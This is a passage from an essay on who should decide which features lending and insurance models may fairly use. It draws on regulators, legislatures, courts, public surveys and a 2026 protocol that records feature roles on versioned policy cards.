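where s is the standard deviation of the protected attribute and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose that men and women are equally likely to own a pet, but that pet ownership goes with a high salary among men only. Pet ownership alone then says nothing about an applicant's sex, but pet ownership and salary together say more than salary alone. The regulator picks the tolerance ε, which is a policy choice like Sharma's threshold for proxies.

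Finally, she changes an applicant's protected attributes, holds the allowed inputs fixed and lets the other inputs change accordingly. Each applicant's decision must stay the same. This is stricter than most causal definitions of fairness, which only require equal probabilities. The regulator can't check every possible applicant, since a thousand yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But she can test a large sample of real applicants, because each check is quick if there are few protected attributes.

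Allowing a feature can make a model fail this test. In a crude example from Chockler and Halpern, all the men in the data have high salaries and high impulsivity, while all the women have low salaries and low impulsivity. The model approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody and passes when no variables are allowed. If the regulator then allows salary, the test holds a woman's salary at "low" and changes her sex to male. This changes her impulsivity to "high", so the model rejects her and fails the test, although it has rejected no real applicants. A regulator who rules on each feature separately could miss such interactions.

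A regulator sees many banks, has no stake in any one model's profits and can demand data that a claimant would struggle to get. But Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the bank might have better machine learning than the regulator and so find correlations that the regulator cannot. Periodic checks on all applications, with fines for concealment, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The regulator's mandate is more doubtful. Chockler and Halpern say that ethicists and society at large may have to resolve which variables to allow, but they give the decision to the regulator because somebody has to make it. They expect interested parties to have a say, and groups who consider a certified model discriminatory to challenge the choice of allowed variables in court. Court challenges would make the regulator accountable, but only after she has decided. To have the public's consent, she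 would need instructions from an elected body.

### What lawmakers did with credit scores

In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, Kiviat (2019) used more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings to examine how US legislators and insurance regulators judged credit scores. Insurers defended the scores by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that customers should pay according to the costs the insurer expects from them. After some early doubts, most regulators accepted that the scores predicted claims, but they and the legislators still wanted to know why.

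Lawmakers heard two explanations for the correlation between low credit scores and extra claims, and both fit the data. Insurers suggested that people who are careless with bills are also careless with cars. In 2009 Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, said that richer drivers choose policies under which they pay for minor damage themselves, and their brokers advise them not to claim for a few hundred dollars, while someone on the minimum wage has to claim. Poverty would then explain both the low score and the extra claims, even if poor people drove just as well. Lawmakers were fairly willing to let insurers charge for carelessness, but much less willing to let them charge for poverty.

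Every state came to restrict the use of credit scores in car and home insurance, but only four banned it outright. Most states let insurers use the scores but distinguished between customers by the cause of their bad credit. A model law that 29 states adopted in whole or part requires insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce, identity theft or at least three months of involuntary unemployment. It also requires them to count several mortgage inquiries within 30 days as one, because lawmakers thought that people who shop around for a loan deserve praise.

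This is impressive work in some ways. Elected politicians asked questions that the insurers considered irrelevant, heard evidence in public and drew distinctions that would not have come from any statistical test. Members of both parties took part, and voters who disliked the results could remove them.

But the lawmakers were more sympathetic to some kinds of bad luck than to others. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2007 that more than a quarter of African Americans in its sample had scores in the lowest tenth, and 3% in the highest tenth. The legislators' association that wrote the model law discussed the higher prices for minorities and people on low incomes, and decided not to address them. Many states barred the scoring models from using race or income directly. These bans changed little, since insurers said they didn't collect this information anyway, and other features can stand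 in for it.

Money also influenced the outcome. In 2006 polls suggested that Oregon's voters would vote to ban credit-based insurance scores, but opinion turned after the insurance industry spent $5 million on a campaign. In fights over proposed bans, insurers argued that people with good scores would have to subsidise people with bad ones. A majority vote is a form of consent, but a weak one for the minority who will pay more. The best defence of the legislature is that its record is public and a later legislature can reopen the question, whereas few people would ever have learned of a ruling inside an insurance company.

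### How much can a legislature delegate?

A parliament cannot rule on each of the 200 features in a lender's model. It can set general criteria and delegate the details, but a case from Poland shows there may be a limit to how much it can delegate.

Polish job centres used to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how software calculated a person's presumed employability from registration data and an interview. According to a memorandum on a later bill in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the interview covered how far someone was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter it, and a counsellor made the final decision. Parliament had put the profiles into a statute in 2014 but left the method of assigning them to the labour minister, who set it in a regulation.

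The ombudsman, the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights (2016), challenged this arrangement. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal unanimously held that the clause empowering the minister was unconstitutional. It relied on articles that require a statute to govern what personal information people must disclose and how authorities collect it, and on one limiting what parliament may leave to ministerial regulations. The clause was to lapse 12 months after the judgment was published.

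The Tribunal ruled on who must set the criteria and did not decide which criteria are fair. The ombudsman had also challenged parts of the minister's regulation as an intrusion on privacy, but the Tribunal closed that part of the case without deciding it. It also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile, although in a follow-up decision it told parliament and the minister that they needed to fill gaps in the procedure.

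The Tribunal reasoned similarly about disability certificates that carried a code for mental conditions. According to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a key criticism was that the rule was in secondary legislation instead of a statute. This reasoning concerns public authorities and the Polish constitution, so it doesn't bind a private lender or a ministry in another country. It is still a good argument that a democratic mandate for a model doesn't automatically extend to whichever features an official later puts into it.

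### Courts and the price of insurance

Courts are supposed to protect people whom the majority has neglected, and they have to give reasons. The EU's highest court, for example, ruled against an exception in a 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women. The directive prohibited sex-based differences in insurance premiums and benefits for new contracts from December 2007, but the exception let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. Belgium permitted them for life insurance, and a consumer organisation and two individuals sued.

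In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012, on narrower grounds than the outcome suggests. The court did not dispute that men and women differ statistically in risk, and it accepted that the EU legislature could choose when to act on equality and could phase in a rule gradually. But it held that once the legislature acts, it must pursue its aim coherently. The exception did not meet this requirement because it had no end date, although the directive aimed at equal premiums and treated men and women as being in comparable situations.

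Its adviser had proposed a broader argument. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010) observed that life expectancy also depends on work, diet, drugs, sport and social conditions, which are harder for insurers to measure. She called sex a "substitute criterion" for these factors and argued that convenience could not justify using it. Here the protected attribute was a proxy for ordinary features, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

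Kokott agreed that deciding how insurers may group people involves political, economic and social choices, and that lawmakers have broad discretion over them. But she thought lawmakers could not breach the basic prohibitions of discrimination. For example, they could not let a health insurer set premiums by skin colour, even though skin colour affects the risk of skin cancer.

Every government and EU institution that took part in the case had defended the exception. In *Advocate-general deems gender-related insurance pricing in violation of discrimination law*, a report in the trade paper Insurance Times, the lawyer Mathew Rutter complained that one advocate general had decided she knew better than the entire industry how to price risk. His complaint has some force against Advocate General Kokott's opinion, in which she made claims about what causes differences in life expectancy. It has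 less force against the judgment, because the court asked whether a law contradicted its own purpose, and judges are better qualified than actuaries to answer that.

The ruling also had drawbacks. According to *Injustice by Generalization*, customers rushed to sign cheaper contracts under the old rules in the autumn of 2012, and insurers would have to run two pricing systems for a long time.

A more serious limitation is that the judges only removed a permission and didn't say which features insurers could use in place of sex, although many candidates are correlated with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) dealt with this. According to a summary published by Mondaq, *Guidelines on the Practical Impact of the Test-Achats Judgment*, insurers may use a factor correlated with sex if it is a true risk factor in its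 own right. For instance, car insurers may use engine size, even though more men than women drive powerful cars. In effect, officials made engine size a legitimate mediator by issuing guidance.

### Professions, affected people and mixed boards

A professional body could set common standards for many companies, with more technical knowledge than a legislature and less stake in any one product. Insurance already has such a profession, but actuaries' standards helped establish the principle that a price is fair if it matches predicted cost, and lawmakers found that principle insufficient. At a 2009 Florida hearing, the actuary Michael Miller argued that every risk factor would fail if insurers had to prove why it worked. He may well have been right, but a profession that reasons this way is unlikely to reject a feature that predicts well. It could more plausibly set standards of evidence, such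 as how to test a feature and report uncertainty, and leave the decision on whether to allow the feature to others.

The people a model scores have the most direct claim to be consulted, and they know things about its features that the data don't show. At hearings on credit scores, some consumers explained that they had a low score, or none, because they had chosen to borrow little or nothing. An insurer's model treated them as risky, though many lawmakers thought they were prudent. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that consent has a distinctive role in deciding how to share the burdens of predictive policing fairly, and that the focus on racial bias has obscured this role. The same argument applies to lending, although borrowers have more choice about dealing with a bank than residents have about dealing with the police.

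But it is hard to say what would count as consent. Clicking "I agree" on a loan application doesn't show that the applicant accepts the use of postcodes. According to an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, people at job centres in Poland did not know how the profiling worked, so they could not have meaningfully agreed to it. Affected people also have conflicting interests, since drivers with good credit scores gain from a feature that costs other drivers money. Surveys don't authorise anyone to act, though they can show what people think. Kiviat found in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, for example, that Americans draw strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that the data are predictive.

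Representatives offer a partial solution. In Poland, the data protection authority, trade unions and civil society groups raised concerns about the profiles, and the ombudsman had the legal standing to bring the case. None of them had to design a better profiling system to do this.

A mixed board would bring several of these candidates together, combining knowledge of the model with experience of its effects. A protocol published in 2026 proposes such a board for assigning roles. One risk is that ten people could share a decision without any of them being accountable for it. Another is that the company that appoints them could keep most of the control. Naming one member as policy owner would address the first problem, but addressing the second would require someone outside the company to choose at least some of the members.

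| Candidate | Expertise | Accountability | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Strong on its own data | Liable, if outsiders can detect harm | Very little |
| Regulator | Good across companies, weaker on each model | Answers to courts and legislature | Indirect |
| Legislature | Weak on models, but can call witnesses | Answers to voters | Strong for majorities |
| Courts | Strong on law, weak on statistics | Must give reasons | Very little |
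| Professional body | Strong on methods | Mostly to its own members | Very little |
| Affected people | Strong on what features mean in practice | Bear the harm, but don't answer for it | Direct, if spokespeople are representative |
| Mixed board | Potentially broad | Weak without a named owner | Partial |

No candidate is strong on every criterion. Affected people come closest on consent, but nobody would hold them accountable for a wrong ruling. The best-informed candidates have the weakest public mandate.

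### Proposing, approving, vetoing and reviewing

These gaps matter less if different bodies hold different powers. The body that proposes a role puts a feature forward with reasons and evidence. The body that approves the role brings it into force and is accountable for it. A body with a veto can block a role but can't replace it with another. The body that reviews an approved role later decides whether to keep it.

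| | Proposes | Approves | Can veto | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's scheme | Bank | Regulator | Courts, if someone sues | Regulator |
| Credit scores in US car insurance | Insurers | Insurers, subject to checks on price filings | State legislatures | Regulators and legislatures |
| Sex in EU insurance, before 2012 | Governments in the Council | Member states | Court of Justice | Member states |

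Whoever knows the data best, usually the organisation, is well suited to propose features. This role carries more influence than it may seem to, because a feature that nobody mentions never goes through the procedure. Chockler and Halpern therefore require the bank to disclose every input, including those for which it requests no special permission.

The approver needs enough expertise to question the evidence and must be someone others can hold responsible. A regulator acting under a statute meets both requirements fairly well. For the many models that no regulator will ever examine, a senior manager with no sales target also meets them fairly well, although that manager still works for the company.

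A veto requires less technical knowledge, because judges and representatives of affected people can recognise an unacceptable feature without knowing how to build a working model that excludes it. But too many vetoes would leave a lender with very few features, and vetoing a useful one can also harm applicants, for instance if the lender responds by lending less. It may therefore be better to let affected groups force a review than to give them an absolute veto, at least for features that no law prohibits.

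The exception in *Test-Achats* shows how review can fail. The directive required member states to publish up-to-date statistics and to re-examine their decision after five years. But these were the same states that had chosen to use the exception, and it continued if they did nothing. The court objected to this lack of a time limit.

An expiry date would reverse that default. Suppose a lender proposes postcode as a legitimate mediator and a regulator approves it for two years. If nobody makes a fresh case for it by then, the lender has to stop using it. The lender has the data and wants to keep the feature, so it makes sense for the lender to have to defend it.

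## What do people choose when asked which features are fair?

Since at least 2017, researchers have asked members of the public which features a model may fairly use, mostly in studies of bail, insurance and credit. The answers show fairly clearly which features people dislike, but they are less helpful for sorting features into legitimate mediators and proxies, because many people object for reasons that have little to do with protected attributes.

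### Ten features in a bail decision

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 576 Americans about COMPAS, the Northpointe tool that courts in Broward County used. Respondents read that judges were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it was to use each of ten features from the tool's questionnaire. Each feature came with a sample question, such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" The table shows the answers of the 196 respondents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site.

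| Feature | Fair (5–7) | Unfair (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
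| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

None of the ten features is a protected attribute, yet most of the crowdworkers rated five of them unfair. The other 380 respondents, who roughly matched the US population, ranked the features similarly but agreed less with one another. A panel that represents the public well may therefore find it harder to agree than a more uniform one.

Respondents also rated every feature on eight properties. Relevance to the decision mattered most by far. Each extra point of relevance, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds of calling the feature fair by 2.47, which would raise a 50% chance to 71%. The odds also rose by 18% to 29% a point when respondents thought that a feature could cause people to breach bail, that it could be assessed reliably, or that defendants could change it by their own choices. The odds fell a little for private information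 and for features that might trap people in a vicious cycle. They did not detectably change with whether using the feature could harm a legally protected group or whether belonging to such a group could cause the feature.

Anyone assigning roles has to know whether group membership influences a feature, but respondents agreed very little about this. Their agreement was below 0.2 for every feature, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

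Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a single formula predicted 88% of the crowdworkers' verdicts from their ratings of the eight properties. They conclude that people seem to weigh the properties in similar ways and disagree mainly about which features have them, so better facts could settle many disputes. This is probably too optimistic about relevance, the strongest predictor. Whether school grades are relevant to a bail decision is partly a question of fairness, and someone who thinks using grades is unfair will tend to call them irrelevant.

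### When everyone hears that the data predict

Kiviat's survey of Americans is a partial test of whether facts settle such disputes, because all the respondents received the same one. In February 2019, 1,095 adults, a nationally representative sample, rated 16 types of data for a car insurer and 16 for a lender. Kiviat told them that, according to the company's statistical analysis, each type helped to predict insurance claims or late repayment. If prediction were enough, all the scores would have been high. These are some of the averages that Kiviat reports, from 1 for very unfair to 5 for very fair:

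| Type of data | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Zip code | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Sex | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Race | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

For lending, respondents leaned towards accepting income and rejecting zip codes, which matches the "income only" ruling for the hypothetical lender described earlier. For car insurance, they rated income as less fair than zip code. While 75% of respondents thought it was fair for an insurer to use speeding tickets, 33% thought it was fair for a lender to do so. This is good evidence that the public, too, would want a separate ruling for each decision.

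Respondents thought it about as unfair for an insurer to look at grocery purchases as at race, even though people choose their groceries, so a feature doesn't become acceptable just because it records voluntary behaviour. When respondents explained their ratings, those who found a feature fair mostly said that it had a logical connection to the outcome, and relatively few relied on the statistics. Those who found a feature unfair often complained that it lumped together people who deserved different treatment. On driving late at night, one wrote: "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Respondents raised this objection much less often about data on hard braking and sharp turns, so they weren't objecting to group averages as such.

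A panel would find some features much harder to judge than others. When asked about lenders using past addresses, 36% of respondents called it fair and 37% called it unfair. Frequent moves may suggest that someone is avoiding debts or getting promoted, and people who interpreted the feature differently rated its fairness differently.

Kiviat's scenarios did not mention whether the data differed by race or sex. The low score for zip codes therefore reflects what respondents thought of using address to predict who repays. It's hard to know how they would have rated address if they had been told that it differs by race. They might also have rated income lower.

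### Writing rules for a credit model

Two recent studies gave participants much more time and more tasks. For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026; first appeared September 2025) recruited 30 people without AI expertise and spent nearly two hours with each. The model used 20 features to classify applicants in a well-known German dataset as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose the features on which it should not discriminate, ranked them, picked or invented a fairness metric for each, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

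The 26 people in the main analysis chose an average of six features each, and together they chose all 20 except the amount of credit. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 participants each, followed by age with 20. But 15 also chose telephone, 12 the number of dependents and 10 the purpose of the loan, none of which the law protects.

Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. For age and telephone, participants most often chose a test of whether changing that feature alone would change an applicant's result. For foreign-worker status, they most often chose equalized odds. Three participants wanted to judge the treatment of people with many dependents by comparing applicants who were alike in some other respect, and one of them mentioned salary and savings. Comparing applicants this way assigns salary a role, because it treats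 salary as an acceptable reason for a difference in treatment.

After choosing metrics, participants could revise their rankings, and 10 of the 26 did. Most of those 10 moved a single feature, usually within their top three, though one replaced credit history with age. So first answers were fairly stable, but a panel that votes before its members work through the details will make some rulings that they would soon change.

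Luo and colleagues left four of the 30 people out of the main analysis. These four thought a fair model uses the right features to judge whether someone can afford a loan, and they cared less about comparing results across groups. The researchers also set aside comments from three of the remaining 26, who wanted to keep features such as gender and telephone out of the training data. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of outcome metrics, but these seven people gave some of the most useful answers for role assignment.

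Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let participants express such views in a February follow-up, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. They asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words and then turn their descriptions into criteria that a computer could check against the same kind of credit model. The participants produced 47 criteria, of which 29 concerned the model's results. The other 18, from 12 participants, concerned procedure, and 10 of these, from 9 participants, excluded named features from training.

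One participant excluded gender, foreign-worker status and telephone. Another objected to gender and to two unprotected features, telephone and the purpose of the loan, but could understand a bank using age, a protected attribute, because some age groups carry a higher risk. The remaining eight procedural criteria were more detailed. One required that credit history and savings count, that gender and age have no weight, and that credit history outweigh everything else.

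The telephone feature fits poorly into a policy that classifies features only as legitimate mediators, proxies or unaffected by the protected attribute. Participants mostly rejected it because it seemed irrelevant ("the whole telephone thing, I think that's just nonsense", said one in the earlier study), and few suspected it was a proxy for anything. If it were unrelated to any protected attribute, the policy would classify it as unaffected and the lender could keep using it. A panel of applicants would want some way to reject a feature for being irrelevant.

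### Do people expect exclusion to work?

As with postcode and home value, removing a feature can leave much of its influence in place. Facebook agreed to remove certain demographic features from a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing audience. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* reports that when the tool was tested with audiences skewed by gender, age, race or political leaning, both the old and new versions reproduced the skews.

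Neither credit study asked participants directly whether they expected this, but several answers suggest they didn't. In the 2026 follow-up, one participant said of gender and foreign-worker status, "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?", though they accepted that a bank might want the data for statistics. A bank that never collected gender would struggle to find out whether its other features were acting as proxies for gender.

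Counterfactual fairness, the most popular metric, has the same weakness. Participants in the earlier study chose it for 31 of their 128 pairings of feature and metric. Luo and colleagues defined it as a test that changes one feature, such as gender, and holds all the others fixed. A model that never receives gender therefore passes automatically, even if it relies heavily on substitutes for gender. Chockler and Halpern's test for regulators avoids this problem by letting the other features change as well.

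A few participants went further. One person in the follow-up combined the counterfactual test for gender with a requirement that men and women receive good ratings equally often, which would expose a feature acting as a substitute for gender. In the earlier study, another participant pointed out that the number of dependents might affect other features.

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) found that many respondents say they prefer algorithms that ignore protected characteristics, but no longer insist on this when they learn that it hurts marginalised groups. Learning this had effects of similar size on the general public, computer scientists and lawyers, so an expert panel would not necessarily react differently.

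Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, surveyed 87 students before and after an hour-long lecture with discussion, which covered the weaknesses of leaving sensitive features out. Students rated whether a program that recommends courses should use gender if this made its recommendations more accurate but led it to recommend science to fewer women. Average support for using gender rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 7 among men and from 1.4 to 1.6 among women, so students were still mostly against it after the lecture. There was no comparison group, and Pierson gave the lecture herself, but the change surprised her, so it's unlikely that the students were just telling her what she wanted to hear.

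### Who sits on the panel

Pierson's students' answers to the question about gender varied more after the class discussion than before it, and the difference between men and women remained. Their views on whether COMPAS was unfair hardly changed, although much of the lecture was about competing definitions of fairness. They changed their minds more about whether courts should use algorithms in place of human judges. Explanation may change people's minds more about what a model does than about what fairness requires.

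The choice of panel members can matter as much as the briefing they receive. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans to rate the fairness of using eight features in bail decisions. Average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, rose by 0.24 points with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale. Respondents of all political leanings nevertheless ranked the features in nearly the same order. A liberal panel and a conservative one would probably agree on which features are least fair but disagree on how many to exclude. For example, the statistical model predicts that one type of respondent would rate juvenile misdemeanours 3.4 if very liberal and 5.0 if very conservative, on either side of the neutral 4.

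Respondents who had attended a bail hearing, about 48 people, also rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than other respondents did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. This doesn't show that attending a hearing changed anyone's mind, but it suggests that a panel without such people would be more lenient towards these two features. Age, sex, race and education had no clear effect on average ratings. Political disagreement also extends to whom a policy should protect. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that people disagree about algorithms that favour historically marginalised groups partly because they disagree about which groups, if any, have been marginalised.

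The participants in all these studies had little at stake. Rejecting a useful feature didn't make anyone's loan more expensive, and no study required a group to agree on a ruling. Luo and colleagues met 18 people in one study and 30 in the earlier one, all in person and recruited partly through a university, so their counts show what kinds of rules people write but not how common each kind is among borrowers. The larger surveys are mostly American. Of the 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, 23 took place only in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice.

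Even so, the surveys give a policy owner a good reason to ask panel members whether they reject a feature and why. A convincing explanation of how telephone relates to repayment might change the minds of members who reject it because it seems irrelevant, but a similar explanation for postcode would not answer the objection that it stands in for race.

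## How would a written procedure for assigning roles work?

Wasif and colleagues set out the 2026 protocol for a mixed board in a one-page appendix. The appendix accompanies software that trains a single model on data that several organisations hold separately, such as a bank's account histories and an employer's income records. Every feature must have a role before the software can constrain a model, and the appendix describes how a lender, hospital or court could agree on those roles.

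### The seven steps

1. A named group acts as policy owner. It includes a regulator or compliance lead where one exists, a policy board from the institution, domain experts and at least one representative of the people affected.
2. The group receives a feature dictionary. Each entry defines a feature and records how the organisation measures it, whether people can manipulate it, what else influences it and how it correlates with the protected attribute. The group also receives a statistical ranking of the features.
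3. The accepted evidence is statutes, written policies, professional guidelines, documented input from stakeholders and checks on the data, such as whether a feature stays stable when the population changes.
4. Starting from the ranking, the group gives each feature a role. It must explain in writing any departure from the ranking.
5. The group records its rulings on a policy card, with a version number, a date, the owners, a reason for each role and links to the evidence. The card comes with a file of roles that the training software can read.
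6. An individual or an auditor can dispute a role. The group then reviews the dictionary entry, reconsiders the evidence and logs a decision, issuing a new version of the card if the role changes.
7. The group re-approves the roles on a fixed schedule, for example quarterly, and also after a major shift in the data, a change in the set of features or a change of policy. Each review reruns the ranking on new data and records what changed.

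The dictionary probably deserves the most work. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank where one program scores new customers for money-laundering risk using nationality and place of birth, which the law allows for that purpose. A second program then uses the score to set credit limits. To the people reviewing the second program, "risk score" looks like an ordinary financial feature. They would learn that it depends on nationality only if the dictionary entry recorded how the bank computes the score.

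Ramadan and colleagues also say that a well-specified fairness requirement should state whom it protects, which characteristics it protects, which features are justified in that context even if they lead to a group difference, and which notion of fairness applies. Of these, the policy card has a field only for the justified features. The card is also attached to a dataset, but a feature's role depends on the decision being made, so a lender that uses one dataset both to approve loans and to choose whom to advertise to would need two cards.

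A program ranks the features by trying to predict each one from the others, with and without a blurred summary of the protected attribute. A feature ranks high if the summary improves the prediction or is related to the remaining errors. Neither score accounts for repayment, so the ranking can show that a feature is tied to age but not that it is useful or acceptable. Wasif and colleagues say the features most sensitive to the protected attribute have limited relevance to the task, but their scores don't measure relevance.

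The board could still end up following the ranking in many of its decisions. Step 4 requires a written reason only when the board departs from the ranking, while step 5 requires one for every role. Step 5's stricter rule is better, because a busy board will otherwise accept the ranking to avoid having to explain a departure.

Software can also draft some of the evidence, which creates a similar risk. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates how much of a group difference runs through each mediator and has a language model write the report. In one example using US census data, women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the tool attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of gender.

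In a second example, Berarducci and colleagues change the background features to native country and "relationship" (a person's position in the household) and add occupation as a mediator. The gap is then 17 points, but gender's total effect is only half a point, and nearly all the rest counts as spurious. "Relationship" is hardly separate from gender, though, because its categories include husband and wife. A board that saw only the report on this example might conclude that it had nothing to decide.

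### Proxies inside the mediators

The role file sorts features into N (unaffected by the protected attribute), M (permitted mediators) and P (proxies, which are not permitted). But Wasif and colleagues define P as a subset of M, which, taken literally, makes every proxy both permitted and not permitted.

This is probably because the program first puts everything that seems to respond to the protected attribute into M, and then picks the proxies from that set. M therefore means "affected by age" at first and "acceptable" later.

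This matters because the software is supposed to edit mediators and leave proxies unchanged. In the sample results for German Credit, the dataset of about 1,000 applicants that the two panel studies also used, employment and housing are proxies. Yet in an example from the same experiments, the software increases an applicant's employment tenure and housing quality. An organisation that adopts the protocol should give each feature exactly one role. It could add a fourth role for features that a panel rejects as irrelevant, such as telephone.

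### From the file to the model

Wasif and colleagues give a worked example of how the file constrains training. Age is the protected attribute. Loan amount and duration are in N, employment tenure and credit history are in M, and housing status and number of dependents are in P. They stress that these roles are only illustrative.

For a 25-year-old applicant, the software creates a second version of the same person as if they were older. It copies the loan amount and duration exactly, replaces employment tenure and credit history with values plausible for an older applicant, and leaves the proxies unchanged. A separate program tries to work out the applicant's age from the proxies and the unaffected features, and training makes this harder. The lender's model then learns by minimising

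prediction error + λ × (average difference between the model's outputs for the two versions) + checks on the edits,

where λ is a weight. The checks penalise implausible edits and leaked information about age.

In Plečko and Bareinboim's scheme, a permitted pathway may carry a group difference. Wasif and colleagues' penalty, however, grows whenever the model's output changes because a permitted mediator has changed with age. They say they want to prevent brittle changes of decision without removing every effect that runs through mediators. How strongly the training reduces these effects depends on λ. A board might permit credit history because it thinks a longer record deserves a better score, then get a model that gives the record less weight than the board intended. The card should therefore record λ along with the roles.

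The word "proxy" could also mislead a board, because the software keeps proxies in the model and is designed to suppress what they reveal. After the model was trained on German Credit, an attacker with access to its internal representation could still guess an applicant's age group correctly 57.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. With the four other methods compared, the attacker was right about 62% of the time. A board that wants a feature removed has to tell the lender to delete it.

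### An invented case: length of credit history

Suppose that a lender uses a scorecard to decide on personal loans. The scorecard adds one point for each year of credit history, up to 20. The protected attribute is age, and the policy owner compares applicants under 25 with everyone else. Every figure in this case is invented. The dictionary entry reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse a personal loan |
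| Definition | Years since the applicant opened their oldest recorded credit account |
| Measurement | Credit bureau file, which omits accounts from abroad |
| Can applicants change it? | Only by waiting |
| Other influences | Recent immigration, choosing not to borrow |
| Link with age | Average of 3 years for under-25s and 15 for others |
| Rank | Second of 20 features |

The case for permitting the feature is that it predicts default. Among applicants with less than five years of history, 8% default, compared with 4% of those with five years or more. Without the feature, the model's AUC drops from 0.74 to 0.72.

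However, the lender approves under-25s 12 percentage points less often than older applicants, and this feature accounts for 5 of those points. The representative of young borrowers adds that a careful 22-year-old can do nothing to get a longer record.

The board votes to make the feature a legitimate mediator and gives its reason in writing: "A longer record gives more evidence that an applicant can manage debt, and no other feature replaces it. One member dissented because young applicants cannot lengthen their record." The board records the decision as version 1.0 of the policy card, approved on 12 January and due for re-approval in April.

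In February, the lender refuses a 23-year-old who opened her first account at 18 and has never missed a payment. She has 5 of the 20 points. She makes a role challenge, arguing that nobody her age can have more than 5 points, however carefully they borrow. She could instead have made an individual appeal, which asks the lender to look at her application again.

The board starts with the dictionary entry, which gives averages but omits the maximum, the applicant's age minus 18. It then asks for finer evidence, and the analysts split the applicants with at least five years of history into three bands (5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, and over 20). About 4% default in each band. The default rate therefore fell only over the first five years, and the scorecard's points for later years gave older applicants an advantage without helping to predict default.

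The board adopts a cap, as Sharma suggested for this kind of feature. Version 1.1, dated 9 March, changes the file of roles as follows:

```
- credit_history_years:        legitimate mediator
+ credit_history_years:        proxy
+ credit_history_years_max_5:  legitimate mediator
```

The log records the challenge, the correction to the dictionary, the new default rates and the reason for the change. It also records that the gap transmitted through the feature falls from 5 points to 2, while AUC stays at 0.74. The lender deletes the uncapped column and retrains the model.

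A 20-year-old can't have more than two years of history, so the capped feature still disadvantages the youngest applicants. The board keeps it because default rates differ within the first five years. Someone could challenge that ruling too, and could dispute the board's reasons and evidence directly.

### Where the card comes from, and how to version it

Wasif and colleagues modelled their policy card on two older kinds of record, Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets. Model Cards date from 2019 and describe a trained model's intended use, test data, performance and known limitations. Datasheets describe datasets in a similar way, and both kinds of record mostly cover things that have already been built.

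Reward Reports, a 2022 format for systems that learn from rewards, are closer to a versioned policy. Their designers meant them to be updated over time to track changes in what a system optimises for. The policy card also records a ruling and attaches a file that the training software has to follow.

Ceccon and colleagues point out that most data documentation is qualitative. They propose a Data Bias Profile, which would report measurements of missing groups, biased outcomes and proxies. A lender could attach one to its policy card as evidence.

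Mavračić (2025) uses the same name in *Policy Cards* for a file of rules that an AI agent must follow while it works. Each rule allows an action, denies it or sends it to a human. The two kinds of card have little content in common, but Mavračić's version control would suit role assignment well. Each card has a three-part version number, and anyone can compare two versions line by line. Exceptions need an approver, a justification and a time limit. A validation program rejects a card if a required field is missing, a value isn't on the permitted list or the end date comes before the start date.

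A lender could have a similar program reject any card that gives one feature two roles, which would have caught the overlap between M and P. The lender could change the first part of the version number for a new decision or protected attribute, the second for a change of role and the third for corrections to the wording. It would also want every card to have an expiry date, which is optional in the abridged format that Mavračić prints, although the owner and creation date are compulsory.

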